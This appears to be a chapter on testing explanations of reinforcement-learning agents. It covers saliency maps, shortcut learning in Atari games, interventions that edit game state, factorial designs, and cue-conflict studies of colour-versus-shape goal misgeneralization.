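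Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, came across the problem while building a different kind of agent, one that chooses its moves with a readable decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers looked more closely at the game, they found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions every ten frames. The correlation between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle was r = 0.996. If we predict the ball's height from the paddle's with a straight line, the typical error, as a fraction of the ball's usual spread, is

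√(1 − r²) = √(1 − 0.992) ≈ 0.09.

The paddle is therefore almost as good a guide to the ball's height as the ball itself. It may even be easier to use, because the ball flickers on an Atari screen. An agent that relies on the paddle wins its training games, so the reward does little to make it learn anything else.

Delfosse and colleagues then examined ordinary pixel agents. The saliency maps highlighted the agent's own paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle, the three things a person would watch. In the normal game, the pixel agents trained with PPO averaged 16.4. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play, about −21.

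In a second test, the opponent's paddle stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. Blüml and colleagues report these scores for pixel agents:

| Algorithm | Normal opponent | Opponent that stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025), a pixel agent fell from a perfect score of 21 to −4.38 in the same test against a motionless opponent, while an agent that saw the frames with the background masked out still scored 20. People did better against the motionless opponent than against the normal one, so the change doesn't make the game harder for them.

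The second test is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the first. The agents had never seen a frame without an opponent, so some of their collapse when the opponent's paddle disappeared could be due to the unfamiliar image. In the second test, the motionless paddle looks normal, and only its relationship with the ball is broken. This result still doesn't prove that the agents ignored the ball. A score of −15 is better than random play, and an agent that combined the positions of the ball and the paddle could also fail when the two disagreed. The shortcut also isn't inevitable for pixel agents, since IMPALA lost only three points, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

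*Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, TU Darmstadt's summary of this research, states the lesson as "Heatmaps are not enough." The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered to the agent. People misread why it mattered, because an opponent is a sensible thing for a player to watch, and a heat map can't show that the agent was using the paddle as a substitute for the ball. Delfosse and colleagues note that maps published in 2018 had highlighted the same objects. Anyone who saw those maps could have hidden the opponent to find out how the agent was using it, but the shortcut stayed unknown until 2024.

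*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* left a similar gap in 2018 when it interpreted a Pong agent that won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But their maps showed little saliency except on the agent's own paddle as the ball approached, so they concluded that it had learned a precise series of actions that worked against this particular opponent. The later results support their suspicion that Pong agents overfit to the opponent, but the maps alone couldn't establish how. The researchers had blurred only the newest frame, and the network had a memory, so it could still have used the ball's path from earlier frames.

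### When maps do expose a shortcut

The same researchers also showed that saliency maps can lead people to the right conclusion. They surveyed 31 students about two Breakout agents, one that relied on the planted hint pixels and a control agent that couldn't use them. The students watched videos of both agents playing, then watched the same videos with saliency maps added. Both times, they said which agent had the more robust strategy:

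| | Hint agent | Control agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

The students also said what they thought each agent mainly used. For the hint agent, 67.7% named the ball before they saw the maps, and 67.7% named the hint pixels afterwards, a large shift toward the correct answer. Their preferences between the agents changed less. Seven more students chose the control agent, but 13 of the 31 still didn't. The survey had no group that watched the plain videos twice, so a second look may account for part of the improvement.

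Several things made this shortcut easy to recognise. The hints had their own strip of the frame and no role in the game. The opponent's paddle in Pong also has its own place on the screen, but it looks like something any sensible strategy would use. The students could also compare the agent with one known to be free of the shortcut, which someone checking a real driving model usually can't do.

More recently, researchers have found other unintended behaviour in the easy case, where the irrelevant feature is a separate object. In 2025, Beylier and colleagues trained agents on a version of Pong with a second ball that was only a distraction. The agents' attention profiles gave most of the relevance to the rewarded ball but some to the distractor, which matched their behaviour, since they still engaged with the distractor in play.

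### What people notice and what they can predict

Saliency maps change which properties people think about. In 2020, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* asked 64 people to predict whether an image classifier would report a cat or a horse in new photographs. For each prediction, participants studied 12 similar photographs along with the classifier's results. Half also saw saliency maps for these examples. Everyone then listed the features they thought the classifier was sensitive to.

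The researchers separated features that a map could highlight, such as legs, ears and outline, from general attributes, such as colour, background and image quality. The first kind made up 83.9% of what people named if they had seen maps and 54.6% if they hadn't. For horses, people with maps named legs, tail, belly and outline more often, and colour and background less often, than people without them.

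The study didn't test whether the classifier used colour, so we don't know whether these answers were right. But the maps gave people no good reason to prefer outline to colour. The researchers chose layer-wise relevance propagation partly because it highlights contours, which most people in their pilot studies liked. People who see a traced outline may well conclude that the network responds to shape, even if the method produced the outline.

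The maps improved predictions only a little. People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). Both groups did worse than someone who always predicted that the classifier would report the animal. That person would have been right 71% of the time, because the classifier reported the animal in ten of the 14 test photographs, sometimes wrongly. People had particular trouble foreseeing mistakes, correctly predicting 46.9% of the false detections and 36.7% of the missed animals. They also expected the classifier to be right in 67.3% of cases, when it was right in only 42.9%.

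An agent's saliency map is harder to interpret than a classifier's, because the viewer also has to work out how a highlighted region affects a long series of actions. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, showed 133 people videos of three Pac-Man agents. One agent had learned from the normal game score, one from power pills alone, and the third had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Some participants saw clips of typical moments. Others saw a strategy summary, made of varied clips from moments when the agent's best action had a much higher Q-value than its second-best. Half of each group also saw saliency maps over the clips.

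Participants chose the objects that mattered most to each agent and earned or lost points according to an answer key. They also compared the agents in pairs and picked the better player.

| Clips | Object score, no maps | Object score, maps | Better agent chosen, no maps | Better agent chosen, maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical moments | 1.5 | 0.73 | 54% | 65% |
| Strategy summary | 2.5 | 2.55 | 70% | 71% |

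The choice of clips made a clear difference, but adding saliency maps did not statistically significantly improve results in either task. When the clips showed typical moments, the object score fell by half when people saw maps, but Huber and colleagues tested only for improvements, so they did not test whether this drop was significant.

Participants' comments help explain this. Fewer than one in three of their justifications mentioned the highlighting, and some participants found it hard to follow in a moving video. In the pilot studies, some people thought highlights spread over the screen meant a good agent that considered a lot of information, when the agent hadn't learned what was important. The maps did help people notice that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. Written descriptions of the agents' strategies also scored higher when maps accompanied the summaries (2.13 against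 1.50), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

The attention profiles of Beylier and colleagues spare people from following a moving map, but a viewer still has to supply the property.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The students had an obvious clue when the hint pixels lit up, but a developer checking a new model may not know what shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation with image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called a model spurious if it reassigned more than 85% of these images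 to the class associated with the signal, and normal if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every signal.

In a study with 200 people, participants judged dog-breed models on a scale from 1, definitely not recommending the model for use, to 5, definitely recommending it. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. These are the median ratings of the spurious model, for which a low rating is correct:

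| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The maps made people less enthusiastic about the defective model but didn't lead them to reject it, even with a warning. Only the group given both a warning and TCAV rejected it. TCAV measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the user names, so users have to suspect the right concept before they start.

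If an image didn't contain the tag or stripes, the saliency maps gave no clear sign that the model had learned to use them. If it did contain the tag, the maps often highlighted it even for normal models. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of dog photographs with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The average similarity was 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that didn't, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that a model used it.

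Both the saliency maps and TCAV performed poorly at detecting the blurred background, even when the experimenters knew to look for it. This signal is the most relevant one here because blur, like a change of colour, alters a property of what is already in the image and adds no object to highlight.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the way Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. In a simple test with pictures of shapes, they found that maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on a measure where perfect maps scored 1. They proposed training a second classifier to tell from a map whether the model relied on a spurious signal. For each signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and kept 60 of the 200 for the final test. Using heat maps, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the signal was a small square,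 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results show that saliency maps can contain information about a shortcut even when people fail to detect it, as they did in the user study. However, the second classifier can't help a developer find an unknown shortcut, because it needs maps from many models already known to have that shortcut.

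### What a map can justify believing

To judge how much a map should change somebody's mind, we can compare how likely it would be under different explanations. Let V be the hypothesis that a driving model responds to vehicles, W the hypothesis that it responds to white patches, and M the map. Bayes' rule gives

P(V | M) / P(W | M) = [P(V) / P(W)] × [P(M | V) / P(M | W)].

The last factor measures the evidence from the map. For the model trained at the depot with white vans, both hypotheses predict a highlighted van, so this factor is close to 1. Someone who thought V four times as likely as W before seeing the map should still think so afterwards, however clearly the map highlights the van. For the hint pixels, the factor is far from 1, because the map would be unlikely to highlight the hints if the agent played by tracking the ball.

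Once a map has passed the checks in the previous section, it can justify believing that changing a certain region changes a certain response in frames like those tested. If that region has no role in the task, the map can also give good reason for suspicion. A change in the map during training can show that the agent has started to rely on a different part of the scene.

A saliency map isn't enough to show that the agent recognises the highlighted object or will cope when the object looks different. The agent may be using a shortcut even when the map highlights a reasonable object, as happened with the opponent's paddle in Pong. Before relying on a map that highlights a car, it helps to work out what the map would look like if the agent used only the car's colour or only its edges. If the map would look the same in both cases, a property edit is needed to tell them apart.

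## Turning a saliency map into a test by editing the game

Researchers who explain an agent with a saliency map rarely edit the game to test their explanation. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted area to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also used it to explain the agent's behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three of the claims.

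One of the untested claims is about colour. In the racing game Enduro, where day and night alternate, an agent with nothing to gain until the next morning started to get ready at dawn. The researchers said it recognised dawn from the light grey sky and orange mountains, but it may instead have used the brightness of the whole scene. Repainting only the mountains would have helped to decide between these explanations.

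In two of the three exceptions, the experimenters changed the game. For example, their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet beside its usual route. The agent kept to its route and didn't eat the pellet.

### A claim that an experiment could refute

Some explanations are worded so loosely that no result could count against them. One paper on Seaquest, a submarine game, concluded that the agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation would show this to be false. They recommend writing claims in this form:

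{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

X is "salient" if the saliency map highlights it, and B is a pattern of actions over many frames. For the driving model trained at the depot, X is the white van ahead. If R is a vehicle detector, B is braking for any vehicle that gets close. If R is a detector of white patches, B is braking for any large white patch. X is the same in both claims, but only the first predicts that the model will brake when a red van pulls in close ahead, so that is the edit to make.

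We also need to know what else an edit changes. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | Changes the pixels | Changes the game state | Changes the concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | yes | no | no | adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | yes | yes | no | mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | yes | yes | yes | moving the player to a new position |

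Most saliency methods distort the game's image, because they blur or cover the picture of a car while the car is still in its lane in the game. In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that accidentally changes other relevant things along with its target.

The same edit can preserve one concept and change another. For example, painting a red car blue preserves "a car in the third lane" but changes "a red object".

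### Moving the tunnel and changing the score

According to a popular account of Breakout, agents learn to make a tunnel through the bricks and then aim the ball at it. Atrey and colleagues trained an agent whose saliency maps highlighted the tunnel. They then edited the game with Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which the experimenter can set the state directly. If the agent recognised tunnels, shifting the bricks sideways should have moved the highlight with the tunnel. The highlight became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. To check whether this was because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern didn't return.

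The highlight therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen, so position is another property to consider. The experiment shows that the map is poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. It doesn't show whether the agent does, because it measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

Atrey and colleagues' second case was Amidar, a game like Pac-Man. The saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Since the game always runs the same way, the agent might have been using the score to look up its next move. They edited the score in four ways: resetting it to 0 every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it at one value, and making it count down from 3,000. They ran each version 50 times and followed the first 1,000 steps.

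All four edits changed the agent's reward, usually because it died early, and some did more damage than others. The saliency of the score display hardly changed, and the correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. So the displayed score affected the agent, but the maps gave little indication of which scores would harm it. When testing an edit, it is better to measure what the agent does than to compare saliency maps from before and after.

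Amidar also shows why watching the game can't replace editing it. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, blur maps tended to highlight enemies more when they were closer to the player, with correlations between highlighting and distance of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlation was −0.13 for one enemy and statistically indistinguishable from zero for the other four. Something else about the moments when enemies came close probably explained most of the pattern.

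### Planning an edit

The first step, before editing the game, is to list the properties that could explain the highlight and write down what each one predicts. If they all predict the same result, the edit isn't worth running.

The next step is to change the game's state and let the game draw the frame. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) does this by overwriting the game's memory as it runs, because the source code of the original Atari games isn't public. In Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours and cells 33 to 43 control their movement. Setting all the colour cells to 0 turns every car black, but the game still draws the cars with their usual sharp outlines, and they can still hit the chicken.

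The frames need checking after each edit to confirm that it worked. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells and overwrites one of them at every step, so changing only that cell has no effect. Some properties may have no memory cell to edit. *JAXtari* (2026) gives users access to the game logic, the state of each object and the code that draws the frame, which should make it easier to soften an outline without moving the object. If the agent learned on a different version of the game, running it first on the unedited game in the new software shows whether its score stays the same, as it should.

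To hold the other properties fixed, the experimenter needs to compare the object's brightness, contrast, size and position before and after the edit, using the agent's own input after any conversion to greyscale. The edit must cover every frame in the stack, because a car that is red in three frames and blue in the fourth seems to flash. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions don't work well on agents with a longer memory, since the effects of one edit may carry over to the next. Starting each version from the same saved moment, with a separate copy of the agent's memory, avoids this.

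The effect of an edit can be measured by action probability or by score. The first measure compares the probability of the action in question at the same moment of the game, drawn with and without the edit. This keeps the situation identical but may miss small effects that accumulate over an episode. The score includes those effects, but the edited game soon reaches different situations from the original, so a fall in score doesn't show which decision went wrong. Using both measures is best. For an agent that outputs Q-values instead of probabilities, the gap between the Q-values of its best and second-best actions can replace the probability.

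Scores also need a baseline. Blüml and colleagues use

change = [(A′ − R′) − (A − R)] / |A − R|,

where A is the agent's score in the original game, A′ is its score in the edited game, and R and R′ are the scores of random play in the two versions. A change of −100% means that the agent has no advantage left over random play. Subtracting the random scores matters because an edit can make points easier or harder to get by luck.

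The last step is to repeat the test over many frames and on several separately trained agents. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from one episode contain far less information than a thousand varied frames. Even varied frames describe only one agent, and another agent trained in the same way may have learned a different cue. Beylier and colleagues set a good example with their Breakout recolouring test, which they repeated on every agent after each million training steps.

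### Freeway with black cars and stopped cars

In Freeway, the agent gets a point each time the chicken reaches the far side, and a collision pushes the chicken back. Suppose a saliency map highlights the cars. The agent might be responding to their colour, outlines, positions or motion. In their work on masked inputs, Blüml and colleagues tested pixel agents on two edited versions of the game, with 30 episodes for each result:

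| Agent | Original game | All cars black | All cars stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.75 | 23.06 | 7.25 |
| C51 | 34.00 | 22.00 | 33.12 |
| DQN | 27.06 | 12.38 | 8.56 |

The PPO agent scored 27% lower when the cars were painted black, although their positions, sizes and speeds were unchanged. Agents that saw only white boxes in place of objects scored as well as before, which supports the claim that these properties stayed the same. The PPO agent therefore did not rely only on the positions and motion of the cars.

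But the fall doesn't show that the agent depended on colour. As with the recoloured bricks in Breakout, the paint changed both the cars' greyscale brightness and their contrast with the background. Suppose the road has a brightness of 0.55, one car 0.75 and another 0.35, so both cars differ from the road by 0.20. After the edit, both differ from it by 0.55, which makes their edges nearly three times as strong. That alone could make an agent that responds to edges do badly.

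Black paint also makes the cars look alike. In the original game, the cars have different colours and speeds, so an agent could learn to predict a car's speed from its brightness. Two other edits would help to separate the loss of this cue from the effect of black itself. The first shuffles the existing colours among the lanes, which keeps the brightness values familiar but breaks their connection with speed. The second paints every car the same existing colour. If the agent copes with both, its trouble with black cars probably comes from the unfamiliar brightness or contrast.

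A chicken that always runs forward and ignores the traffic would also be a useful baseline. Random play scores 0 in Freeway, but always running forward should do much better, because a collision only delays the chicken. If this strategy scores close to 23, the PPO agent may have stopped responding to the cars altogether when they turned black, even though it kept 73% of its points.

Delfosse and colleagues checked whether black cars make the game harder. Their PPO agents' score fell from 31.4 to 24.6 when the cars turned black, but agents trained with black cars from the start scored 32.7. Black cars are therefore no harder to avoid, and the drop comes from what the original agents had learned. Human players' score rose from 21.7 to 29.3. There may have been as few as three players, and since black cars are no slower than coloured ones, they probably improved through practice.

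Stopping the cars had a much larger effect on the PPO agent, lowering its score by 77%. It is tempting to conclude that motion matters more to this agent than colour. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 20, so the result varied enormously, and the C51 agent scored about as well as before. The edit can also change where the cars are. In their larger study of simplified games, Blüml and colleagues tested two versions with stopped cars, including one in which the cars stood at the edge of the frame:

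| Agent | Original game | Cars stopped at the edge | Cars stopped (other version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 | 39 | 7.56 |
| M-DQN | 34 | 40 | 0.38 |
| C51 | 32 | 34 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 11 | 35 |
| DQN | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| i-DQN | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Neither version has moving cars, yet PPO and M-DQN did better than in the original game in one and almost failed in the other, while IMPALA showed the opposite pattern. The position of the stopped cars must matter a great deal. If we want to test motion, stopping the cars is what Atrey and colleagues call a fat-hand intervention. The two studies are also hard to reconcile. The smaller one also describes its stopped cars as standing at the edge, but its PPO agent scored 7.25, compared with 39 in the larger one. This may be partly because the smaller study trained its PPO agents for 40 million frames and the larger one for 200 million.

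Even with position under control, a low score wouldn't prove that the agent measures speed. An agent might have learned to wait whenever a car is in a certain place and to go once it has left. It needs only the newest frame to do this, but if the car stops in that place, the agent waits forever and scores low. Filling the stack with copies of the newest frame is a more direct test for motion, because an agent that uses only that frame will respond as before.

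### Other games with altered appearance

The larger study covered 17 games and about 30 altered versions, most of them intended to be as easy as the original or easier. All six algorithms for pixel agents did worse overall on the altered games. About 130 people played 15 of the games, with one altered version of each. Their average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 games and lower in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, which held up best of the pixel agents, lost more than half its performance in ten of the 15.

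For the present question, the most useful versions are those that changed only how things looked:

| Game | Edit | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | player's boxer red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → −2 |
| Breakout | paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 8 |
| Riverraid | new colours throughout | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 11,251 → 379 |
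| Amidar | player drawn as a paint roller | 867 → 71 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 | 666 → 529 |
| Amidar | enemies drawn as pigs | 867 → 480 | 1,052 → 1,313 | 1,215 → 1,122 | 666 → 70 |

In Boxing, Breakout and Amidar, the agents' performance usually dropped most when the edit changed the object they controlled. PPO and IMPALA played Amidar about as well when the enemies were changed to pigs, but lost most of their score when their own figure was changed to a paint roller. This may be because an agent needs to locate the object it controls before it can use anything else on the screen. The i-DQN results for Amidar show the opposite pattern, and they differ so much from the rest that the experiment is worth repeating before anyone relies on them.

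The Boxing edit has the same problem as Freeway's black paint. The player's boxer is normally white and the opponent black. Painting the player red makes it much darker in greyscale, and so more like the opponent. A person can easily see the red boxer, but the agent may no longer be able to tell which boxer it controls. The score falls to around 0, which could mean that the agent needs a white boxer or that it needs the two boxers to differ. One way to test this would be to paint the player black and the opponent white, which swaps their colours but keeps them different.

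Changes to the rules are even harder to interpret as evidence about vision. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo, the PPO agent's score dropped from 13,525 to 0. People find this version much easier, because they can simply walk up to the baby kangaroo they are meant to rescue. But when Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents without these dangers, those agents also scored 0. In the original game, punching monkeys brought 4.5 times as many points as rescuing the baby. Removing the monkeys took away the agents' main source of reward, so the score of 0 is not evidence about how they recognise a monkey.

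An agent may fail any of these tests simply because it has never seen anything like the edited frame. The failure matters for deployment whatever its cause, but this is a serious problem for anyone trying to explain the agent, because any sufficiently strange edit could lower the score. Making the change in small steps can help. If performance falls gradually as brightness moves away from its usual value, the agent probably depends on brightness over a range. A control edit that is equally strange but affects something irrelevant also helps, as does shuffling colours the agent has already seen.

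### Changing two properties together

Testing one property at a time leaves out an important possibility, which is that the effect of one may depend on another. A two-by-two design tests every combination of two edits. In an invented example, we record how likely a driving model is to brake for a car, with its original or new paint and with sharp or softened edges. The new paint has the same contrast with the road as the old. These are the average probabilities over a large set of frames:

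| | Sharp edges | Softened edges |
|---|---|---|
| Original colour | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| New colour | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The colour effect is how much the probability falls when we repaint the car. With sharp edges it is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and with softened edges it is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. The average colour effect is therefore

(0.55 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.525.

The edge effect is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 in the original colour and 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05 in the new one, which gives an average of 0.075. The interaction is the difference between the two colour effects:

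0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05.

The two edge effects give the same interaction, 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. (Some textbooks divide the interaction by two.) This model depends mostly on colour and slightly on edges, and the colour effect is nearly the same whether the edges are sharp or soft. Neither edit changed the car's shape, so the model may still respond to the car as an object, needing both a familiar colour and a car-like shape.

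Detecting a small interaction takes a lot of data. If each of the four probabilities has an independent standard error of 0.02, the average colour effect also has a standard error of 0.02, so an effect of 0.525 is clearly not noise. The interaction has a standard error of 0.04, because it combines all four errors without averaging them, so an interaction of 0.05 could easily be noise. Using the same frames in all four versions usually reduces the error, because differences between frames largely cancel out.

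The Freeway results give three of the four scores needed for a two-by-two test of car colour and motion. The PPO agent scored 31.75 with the original cars, 23.06 with black cars and 7.25 with stopped cars. HackAtari can combine the two edits, but Blüml and colleagues don't report a score for cars that are both black and stopped. Even with that score, the interaction would be hard to measure. A score of 7.25 can't fall much further, so turning the cars black would seem to matter less when they are stopped, even if the agent was just as sensitive to colour. The probability of moving forward, measured on matching frames, would be less likely to have this problem.

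### When one cue can replace another

Now suppose that a different model gives these probabilities:

| | Sharp edges | Softened edges |
|---|---|---|
| Original colour | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| New colour | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The model uses the car's colour and edges as redundant cues, and either is enough to make it brake. Repainting the car has no effect on the probability of braking, and softening its edges lowers it by only 0.02, but with both edits together the probability falls to 0.10. Someone who tried the edits only separately would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither cue, and might decide that it recognises the car as an object.

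The colour effect is 0 with sharp edges and 0.78 with softened edges, so the interaction is 0 − 0.78 = −0.78. The average effects, 0.39 for colour and 0.41 for edges, are misleading because each individual effect is either close to zero or about 0.8. When the interaction is large, it is better to report all four probabilities.

Redundant cues are plausible wherever two properties always occurred together in training, because nothing then pushes the network to rely on only one. They also make an agent look safer than it is. This model would pass tests with repainted cars in clear weather and with familiar cars in fog, but fail to brake for a repainted car in fog.

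Occluding a region removes all its cues at once. If occlusion changes the agent's response a lot but editing any single property barely changes it, the agent may be relying on several cues that can substitute for one another, or on a property that nobody has edited. This pattern is a reason to test combinations of edits and look for further properties.

Each added property doubles the number of versions each frame needs, so two properties need four, three need eight, and four need 16. That is manageable in a game, where the computer can draw thousands of frames quickly, but slow if somebody has to check every edit by eye.

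An approach that takes less work is to change each property of the original car separately, then change every property at once and restore each one separately. For the model with redundant cues, restoring only the colour raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.88, and restoring only the edges raises it to 0.90. These restorations make both cues obvious, although changing them one at a time revealed almost nothing.

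By contrast, a model that needs both cues together stops braking when either property is changed, and restoring only one doesn't bring the response back. With four properties, testing single changes and single restorations takes ten versions, including the original and the fully changed car, instead of 16. These tests can still miss more complicated patterns, such as an agent that needs any two of the four properties. That agent would keep braking after any single change and stay unresponsive after any single restoration, so neither set of tests would find anything. But it would still respond very differently to the original car and the fully changed one, which would show that some combination was left to find.

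## Making the agent choose between colour and shape

When an agent fails after a property edit, it may have needed that property, or the unfamiliar frame may have disrupted its behaviour. A cue-conflict test reduces this doubt by offering the agent two objects and recording which one it goes to. In training, the goal always has the same colour and shape, such as a yellow line. In the test, one object has only the goal's colour and the other has only its shape. If the agent goes straight to one of them, it can still act in the unfamiliar frame, and its choice is evidence about which property it learned to follow. "Preference" here only means how often the agent reaches one object before the other.

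### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in mazes of many sizes. They put the line in a random place each time, because position can also become a cue. They trained another agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese.

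In the next test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. In an earlier version of the experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow gem, then tested with a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. The agent chose by colour both times, although the training reward did not favour colour over shape.

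The 89% is less impressive than it looks. The game draws the maze at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives it at 64 by 64. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, checked 100 mazes and found that shrinking the image made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Suppose an agent has no preference, goes to whichever object it can see, and chooses at random if it sees both or neither. It would reach the gem in

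0.5 + (0.5 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.65

of the mazes, so 65% is a fairer baseline than 50%. In the largest mazes, the objects that did survive were only one to four pixels in size, which is enough to show a colour but hardly a shape.

### Red, green and blue channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the test without these faults. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares, so both shapes stayed visible, and there were no dead ends where the agent had to cross one object to reach the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours, with the red, green and blue channels each fully on or fully off. Training took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training mazes.

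Each agent ran through 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent took about four steps to reach an object and a random one took 96, so an agent that had lost its way was easy to spot. Agents also walked over an invisible object about 20% of the time on their way to the goal, so an agent that reaches one object first in 80% of mazes has as strong a preference as this test can show.

The first 100 agents learned to find a yellow line against textured backgrounds. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred the line. An agent that ranked colour above shape should have chosen the gem both times.

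The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose is that yellow on a screen is red plus green. An agent can find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both, and training doesn't favour either. On a black background, an agent that uses only one channel would see the following:

| Channel the agent uses | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | both objects | only the gem |
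| Green | only the gem | both objects |

An agent that uses the green channel goes to the gem in the first test because it can't see the line. In the second test it sees both objects, and the green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training. The agent therefore seems to follow colour in one test and shape in the other, although it uses the green channel in both.

To check this, they trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as if they used both channels. Agents that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as predicted in the table. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56).

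That leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well. The results for agents trained on a red line are even harder to explain. Red uses only one channel, so a yellow line should look to them like the goal. But given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose each, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know why.

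Some seeds can also produce very unusual agents. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If one seed in 500 produces such an agent, someone who trains ten agents has a 98% chance of seeing none. A preference found in a few agents is therefore weak evidence about the next one, even if it is trained the same way.

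### Shape wins in another maze

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested many more objects. They used 12 goals: crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings, each in black, red or blue. They trained one agent on each goal, then further trained eight copies of each agent, one on each red or black goal, for a total of 108 agents (12 + 12 × 8). For the test they added green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first or whether it ran out of time.

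They first asked whether these choices were coherent. An agent might choose a red ring over a blue cross and a blue cross over a green plus sign, but then choose the green plus sign over the red ring. In that case, it would make little sense to talk about what the agent prefers. To find out, they gave each object a score V using the Elo system, which ranks chess players, so that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

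If A scores 200 points more than B, the agent should reach A first 76% of the time. If B also scores 200 more than C, the agent should choose A over C 91% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the object with the higher score was the one the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

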